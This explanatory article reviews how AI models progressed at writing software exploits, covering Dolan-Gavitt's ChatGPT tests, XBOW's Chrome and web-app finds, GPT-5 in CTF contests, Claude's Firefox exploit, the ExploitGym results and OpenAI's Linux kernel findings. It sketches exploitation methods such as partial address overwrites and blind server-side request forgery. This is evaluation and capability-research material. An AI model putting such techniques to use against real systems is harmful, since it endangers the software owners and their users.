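The team built the winning exploit between 2 and 7 August 2026 and spent about $40,000 on AI use. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a similar exploit would have taken four people six to nine months. But XBOW had set itself the challenge in January and took two months to build its first complete Chrome exploit, so the six days are how long an experienced team needed to build another one with its methods already in place. Dolan-Gavitt's estimate is an expert's judgement, and no team attempted the same task without AI for comparison.

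One version of the exploit nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws it used. The team had built the exploit from interchangeable parts and had backups ready, so they replaced that part and got it working again.

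## What did people conclude from the demonstrations, and were they right?

Before Dolan-Gavitt tried ChatGPT on a hacking exercise, researchers had little evidence of how much code models would help attackers. In the July 2021 paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's researchers wrote that criminals could misuse such models, but that Codex did "not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". The "Pop Quiz!" study gave little reason to doubt them, since Codex did no better than guessing on the main quiz. However, reading a program is a different skill from writing malware.

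Fernick (2021), who worked at the security company NCC Group, wrote in *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3* that "we don't know" whether models could write exploits. Fernick knew of no demonstration but had reasons to think it possible. GPT-3 could already turn an English description into working code, and it had learned from Wikipedia, whose articles on common flaws often include sample code for exploiting them. Fernick proposed a benchmark to find out. A year later, ChatGPT's exploit for the classroom exercise showed that a model could write one in an easy case.

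### The response to his tests

The news site CyberScoop built its December 2022 article on AI and malware around the ChatGPT test. It called the result "nearly remarkable", but added that a mistake on such a basic exercise did not inspire confidence. Stephen Tong, founder of the security company Zellic, told the site that ChatGPT was good at producing work that is "95% correct". The exploit fits that description, since it was useless until ChatGPT corrected its length. Hammond Pearce, who had led the Copilot study, thought Copilot's code was probably no worse than a first-year intern's, but the study had not tested that comparison.

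NYU's engineering school publicised the finding about Copilot's blocked words and, later, Dolan-Gavitt's work at XBOW. The popularity of GPT-WPRE suggests that programmers also took an interest in his code, although it doesn't show how many people used it.

All of this is evidence that people noticed the demonstrations. To measure whether the tests changed opinions, someone would have to survey security researchers before and after them, or study who cited the tests and why. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of Dolan-Gavitt's posts from that of ChatGPT, which his readers could try themselves.

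*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), one leading CTF player's account, suggests that early successes changed few minds. It reports that after GPT-4 came out, a single prompt could solve many medium-difficulty puzzles, but players "did not think too much of it" because the hard puzzles were mostly out of reach and the time saved did not ruin the contests. The mood changed with Claude Opus 4.5, which could solve almost all the medium puzzles and some hard ones. Teams could then run an agent on every puzzle for the first hour and work only on what was left.

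### The forecast and the objection

In the CyberScoop article, Dolan-Gavitt predicted that if ChatGPT could not write code for "real world software vulnerabilities", a model would be able to within "the next couple years". He reasoned that attack code is mostly ordinary code. Malware and legitimate software both open network connections and encrypt files, so a model that improves at programming should also improve at writing attacks, even if nobody trains it to. ChatGPT had also got the hard part of the exercise right, and its one mistake was easy to detect.

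Matt Suiche, a director at the digital forensics company Magnet Forensics, was more sceptical. Suiche told CyberScoop that writing exploits, especially modern ones, "requires the invention and use of new techniques", which AI could not do yet. The best argument for this view is that a classroom exercise leaves out the defences that make modern software hard to attack:

- Address randomisation puts a program's code and data in a different part of memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite an address does not know what to replace it with.
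- A stack canary is a secret number stored next to the address a function will return to. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the number as well, and the program stops.
- A sandbox, such as Chrome's, may still confine an attacker who defeats both.

An exploit may have to get past multiple defenses. When developers block one trick, attackers need another, and a model trained on published exploits will mostly have learned tricks that the developers have also seen.

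Suiche and Dolan-Gavitt could both be right, since Suiche was describing the AI of 2022 and Dolan-Gavitt was predicting what would come next. Their underlying disagreement is about whether a model has to invent something before it can attack real software.

### What models could do by 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, the AI system XBOW had found a flaw in 2FAuth, an open-source web application that people used to generate login codes. XBOW's *SSRF & URI Validation Bypass in 2FAuth* describes the flaw, which let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice (server-side request forgery). The flaw has a 2024 number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 2FAuth's developers fixed it. If this counts as a real-world exploit, Dolan-Gavitt's forecast came true on time. But such an attack takes much less work than taking over a browser, and XBOW is a system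 built around language models, not a model working alone.

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 competed in CTF contests against some of the world's best teams. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes pasting the puzzles into ChatGPT or giving them to the Codex agent. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest contests. The organisers had written the puzzles for the event, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers.

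One puzzle shows how GPT-5 handled a problem it had not seen before. GPT-5 had to recover a secret key of 21,481 binary digits from 19 signed messages. The signing method hid each digit by flipping it at random, but only about 42% of the time. The messages gave 760 noisy readings of each digit. About 319 of them would be 1 if the digit was 0, and about 441 if it was 1. Chance typically moves these totals by only about 14, so adding up the readings revealed the key. GPT-5 took 35 minutes, while the median time for the human teams that solved the puzzle was almost six hours. Averaging out noise is an old statistical method, but GPT-5 had to discover that it would work on this scheme.

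Models took longer to exploit browsers. In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Claude Opus 4.6 had written an exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It was the first time they had seen a model write a browser exploit with so little help. They had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox. They ran the test about 350 times, with various hints about where to look, and Claude produced a working exploit only twice.

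Two months later, Wang, Schiller and colleagues released *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of the kind Fernick had proposed, built from 898 known flaws in real software. For each flaw, an agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours to write an exploit that ran its own code and retrieved a flag. The team first tested the agents with standard defences turned off, then turned the defences on and had each agent retry the tasks it had solved.

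| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview: defences off | Mythos Preview: defences on | GPT-5.5: defences off | GPT-5.5: defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

These totals understate what the agents could do. Wang and colleagues did not count another 69 tasks in which Mythos Preview captured the flag, or another 90 in which GPT-5.5 did, because the agents used a different flaw from the one they had been given. Each agent also had only one attempt per task. When the team allowed six hours, Mythos Preview solved 204 tasks and was still making progress at the end. Some of the remaining flaws may be impossible to exploit.

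Newer models do much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra adapted for security work, and OpenAI offers it only to approved customers.

Dolan-Gavitt's forecast was therefore about right for web applications, but more than a year too early for exploits that get past the defences of browsers and operating systems. He did not specify which he meant, and that ambiguity made the forecast easier to get right.

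Suiche was right about the AI of 2022, but the ExploitGym results count against the claim that exploits require new techniques. The agents mostly got past the defences with known methods. For example, they got around address randomisation by overwriting only part of an address and guessing the few digits they didn't know. Still, the defences stopped most of the exploits, including 71% of Mythos Preview's, as Suiche's argument would suggest.

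Models could also invent techniques by November 2026, less than four years after Suiche said they could not yet do so. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how its agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. They confirmed 948 and wrote patches for them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the agents used at least 10 previously unknown techniques. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced only 166 exploits with the same set-up.

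OpenAI's assessment of its own models changed too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company delayed the release of Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. But how hard hacking is for criminals also depends on whether they can get a model to cooperate. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's ordinary safety filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88% of cases, and in the rest the model made no progress towards an exploit.

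### What a single demonstration can prove

A single success is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. If a model solves a certain kind of puzzle 5% of the time, someone who tries 20 puzzles has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they post only that success, their readers may think the model is reliable. Fernick cites OpenAI's finding that one version of Codex solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, but 77.5% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to work.

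Anthropic's Firefox test would have had the same problem if Ben Asher and colleagues had published only the transcript of the successful exploit, because readers could not have known that hundreds of attempts had failed. Single runs can also mislead people who compare models. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in seven. At those rates, someone who watched one run of each model would see the same outcome from both 38% of the time.

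Dolan-Gavitt's early tests had other weaknesses. He chose the tasks, which were often familiar ones, and he could spot a model's mistakes himself. His expertise matters less when a computer can check the work. Reworr and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong solutions to CTF puzzles in 2025, but fixed them in one try when the researchers showed it the error message. An analyst reading ChatGPT's explanation of a compiled program has no automatic check, so a model that is often wrong is much less useful for that task.

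A success rate of two exploits in about 350 attempts may be good enough for an attacker, who can discard the failures, though it would be poor for a tool that has to work every time. One confirmed success also disproves the claim that models cannot do something at all. In 2021, Fernick did not know whether a model could write any exploit, and one example was enough to answer that.

Dolan-Gavitt also published the code for much of his work, so others can check it or try the same tasks on newer models. They cannot repeat the ChatGPT test exactly, because OpenAI has since replaced the 2022 model. He posted the failed attempts at the OpenVMS browser too, which few demonstrations include.

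### Does his job at XBOW matter?

A post about an impressive exploit also advertises XBOW's product. On 17 July 2024, XBOW published Dolan-Gavitt's account of an exploit that had "shocked" him, and 13 days later it announced a $20 million investment. The company has little reason to publicise its failures, though this does not make the account false.

In June 2025, XBOW reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard*, reports that XBOW had submitted more than 1,000 reports. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* lists 285 vulnerabilities. The figures may differ because a submitted report is not necessarily a confirmed flaw. A Hacker News commenter, hinterlands, in *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester,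 has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, praised the company's efforts to remove false reports but called the idea that XBOW was the country's best bug hunter "a bit of a marketing gimmick". Many of the site's programmes pay little and do not attract the best researchers, so a system that can submit reports in bulk has an advantage.

Dolan-Gavitt's July 2025 thread was about one of XBOW's finds. His colleague Alvaro Muñoz explains in *Another Byte Bites the Dust* (2025), on the company's blog, that XBOW could make a server send requests but could not see the replies. It found a way to use this to read any file on the server, one byte at a time. Muñoz called it "probably my favorite" of XBOW's discoveries, so it was a hand-picked example rather than a typical one. The software was open source and its developers had fixed the problem, which supports the claim that the flaw was real. But XBOW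 withheld the name of the HackerOne programme where it found the flaw, which makes the claim harder for outsiders to confirm.

Dolan-Gavitt's employment is therefore a reason to ask who else has checked a result. The 2FAuth post names the software and the version that fixed the flaw, and Google confirmed the flaws that XBOW's Chrome exploit used and paid for the report. Those results deserve nearly as much weight as if an independent researcher had published them. In a talk that NYU quotes, Dolan-Gavitt himself warned his audience "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", and argued for confirming each one with ordinary software. The advice is sound, but it is also a selling point for XBOW, which checks its findings this way. Such checks can show that a flaw is real, but not how many targets XBOW attacked without finding anything.
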